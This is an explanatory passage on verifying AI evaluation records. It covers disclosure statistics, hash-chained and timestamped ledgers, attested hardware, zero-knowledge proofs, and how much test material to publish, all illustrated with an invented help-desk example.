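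Disclosure rates also depend heavily on how results are averaged. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers named the serving platform 2% of the time and disclosed temperature less than 25% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 2% counts every result in Every Eval Ever equally, while the temperature figure gives equal weight to each of 31 source formats. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the formats equally for both fields, they found the platform in 27% of records and the temperature in 23%. One source, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results, so any figure that counts results equally mostly describes alphaXiv.

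Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. This figure depends on how well their software matches reports of the same test. In samples of 200 names of each kind, it identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it files one benchmark under two names, matching results from two parties can be counted as separate results, each reported by only one party.

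Results can also appear to disagree because they were wrongly matched. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the study lists a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. This threshold doesn't account for chance variation, and on a test with 30 problems, two extra correct answers are enough to exceed it.

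The study's median score for benchmark documentation was 10.7%, so a typical benchmark had about three of 28 fields. But 424 of the 635 benchmarks had no automatically generated description to supply those fields. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the others 11%. The median therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the software had described.

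The study can't show what developers keep in private. If the help desk published only the claim "our assistant passes 90% of test questions", the study would flag it, even though the help desk's ledger includes the temperature and the length limit. The audit of 13 providers described earlier had the same limitation. The 96.5% is good evidence that outsiders usually can't repeat a published test from the details in these records, but weak evidence about how carefully anyone ran the test.

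### Three entries in a chain

Even if the help desk shows an auditor its complete ledger, the auditor still has to ask whether someone edited the September score after the December re-run went badly.

Every Eval Ever has a rule against such edits. Contributors correct an accepted record by adding a new one, and a faulty record stays in the database with a retraction flag. Readers have to trust the maintainers to follow the rule. The maintainers plan to add a pointer from each replaced record to its replacement, which would change the old file's hash. The help desk should instead leave the old file unchanged and have the new entry point back to it.

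A company can make later edits detectable by linking the entries. For each entry, it computes a hash $h_i$ from the entry's text together with the hash of the entry before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{entry}_i)$$

A reader can check this toy version by hand. Each fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the number of passes, and dividing by 997. The chain starts from 1, so the first fingerprint is 31 + 900 = 931. For the second, 31 × 931 + 897 is 29,758, which leaves a remainder of 845.

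| Entry (invented) | Passes | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 900 to 920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, baseline | 900 | 931 | 951 |
| October, new engine | 897 | 845 | 468 |
| December, re-run | 878 | 154 | 431 |

Changing the September score changes every later fingerprint. An auditor who wrote down 154 in December can recompute the chain at any time and will notice if the last number is now 431. This toy example has only 997 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find other entries that also end in 154. A real ledger would use a function such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same output.

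If the company holds the only copy of the chain, an employee who changes 900 to 920 can recompute all the fingerprints, and the new chain will be consistent and won't reveal the change. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as a timestamping service, which returns it with the date and a digital signature. Anyone can later confirm that the entries existed in that form by that date. Entries made since the last timestamp can still be changed without detection, for up to a week if the company sends one fingerprint a week.

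The outsider doesn't need to see the entries. However, if an entry contained only a pass count, the outsider could hash all 1,001 possible counts and find the one that matches. Adding a long random string to each entry prevents this. The company should also put only the hashes of large files in the chain. Then, when Piotr Nowak deletes the stored replies that contain customers' names, the chain will still verify, although nobody will be able to check those replies.

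All this shows that nobody changed an entry after the timestamp, but not that the entry was correct. If Nowak typed 900 when the harness had reported 890, or if the grader was too lenient, the chain still protects the wrong number.

Someone could also run the battery five times and enter only the best result. If ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 5.5 items, the best of five runs will be about 6 items above the average, so the company would log about 906 passes for an assistant that normally gets 900. The gain could be much larger if each run used a different prompt. To prevent this, the company can add a timestamped entry before each run that states its planned settings and purpose. The company would then have to explain any plan without a result. This is a small version of preregistration, in which researchers record their method before they collect data, and the International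 Network counts it as best practice.

### Proving which model ran

Even an honest, unaltered entry may name the wrong model. A developer can help by publishing a digital signature on the hash of its weights file. The help desk can then confirm that it downloaded the file the developer released. If the company makes its own 8-bit copy, the copy has a different hash, so the developer's signature does not cover it. The company must then sign its copy and record how it made it. Customers of a rented endpoint get no file, so they cannot make this check.

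Attested hardware can show a remote checker which software it is running. Some processors have a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The checker can then verify the signature and compare the hash with the expected one. Schnabl and colleagues have proposed "attestable audits" using such hardware. A developer could load secret weights and a tester could load secret questions, and both would receive the score without seeing each other's material.

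Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before. The attestation also covers only the machine that ran the test. A customer can't tell whether the public endpoint serves the model that was tested unless that endpoint also runs on attested hardware.

In 2024, South and colleagues proposed verifying model evaluations with zero-knowledge proofs, which don't require anyone to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave the reported results. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights.

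The obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. Suppose the help desk's model has 8 billion weights and each test item takes 300 tokens, including the prompt. The model does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so the whole battery takes

$$8\times10^{9} \times 300 \times 1{,}000 = 2.4\times10^{15}$$

multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them. Producing a proof takes much longer than the calculation it covers. If it took a thousand times as long, a battery that runs in half an hour would need three weeks. Proof systems also generally work with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model's floating-point arithmetic first. The proof then applies to the converted model, which may answer some questions differently.

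For the help desk, having an outside tester repeat the 1,000 items for $15 is a far better value than attestation or proofs, even though the tester has to see the questions. Those methods make more sense when a developer refuses to release the weights, the tester refuses to release the questions, and a lot depends on the score.

### What to publish and what to hold back

A company could avoid much of this machinery by publishing all its records, but some would do harm if made public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default. It recommends that evaluators publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. It gives three reasons to withhold material: a dataset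 may contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon; details of a successful attack may help other attackers; and developers may train on published test questions, on purpose or by accident.

Withholding a few questions may not solve the training problem, because developers can generate thousands of similar questions from the public ones. ISED concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, and says they still disagree about how much. Private questions make replication harder, but outsiders can still do some checks. The help desk could publish each item's verdict under a random identifier, without the question. Readers could then compare two runs item by item, but they could not judge whether the questions were good.

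ISED's reasons do not include trade secrets. A company may well want to hide its system prompt from competitors, and a developer may not want to reveal how it serves its models, but neither needs to hide these things from everyone. The help desk could publish a hash of its prompt and let an auditor read the text and confirm that it matches.

ISED addresses the conflict between openness and security by separating three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developers or owners of the system. Developers may need the details of a weakness to fix it. For the help desk, the division could look like this.

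| Audience | What the company shares (invented) | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, date, model, settings, 90% with its interval, untested uses, the company's own interest | Questions, replies, any wording that extracts customers' data |
| Auditor | The whole ledger, including questions, replies and dissent | Customers' real names, unless the audit concerns a leak |
| Model's developer | Failures the developer could repair, including wording that extracts data | The private test questions |

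The developer's row shows why it is hard to rank audiences by how much they may see. The developer should be among the first to learn about a successful attack, but because it trains the next model, it should be the last to get the private questions. So the company has to decide who may see each kind of material separately.

Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the auditor. A company may choose a friendly auditor, or one who only checks that every field is filled in. The company can reduce this concern by publishing the auditor's name, who paid for the audit, and what the auditor did.

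A small audit can be useful. After the company has timestamped its baseline run, the auditor could pick 50 of the 1,000 items at random and mark the stored replies without seeing the recorded verdicts. If someone had falsified 50 of the 1,000 verdicts, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would then have to work out whether any disagreement came from a falsified verdict or an honest difference over a borderline reply, which is easier if the ledger includes the marking scheme.
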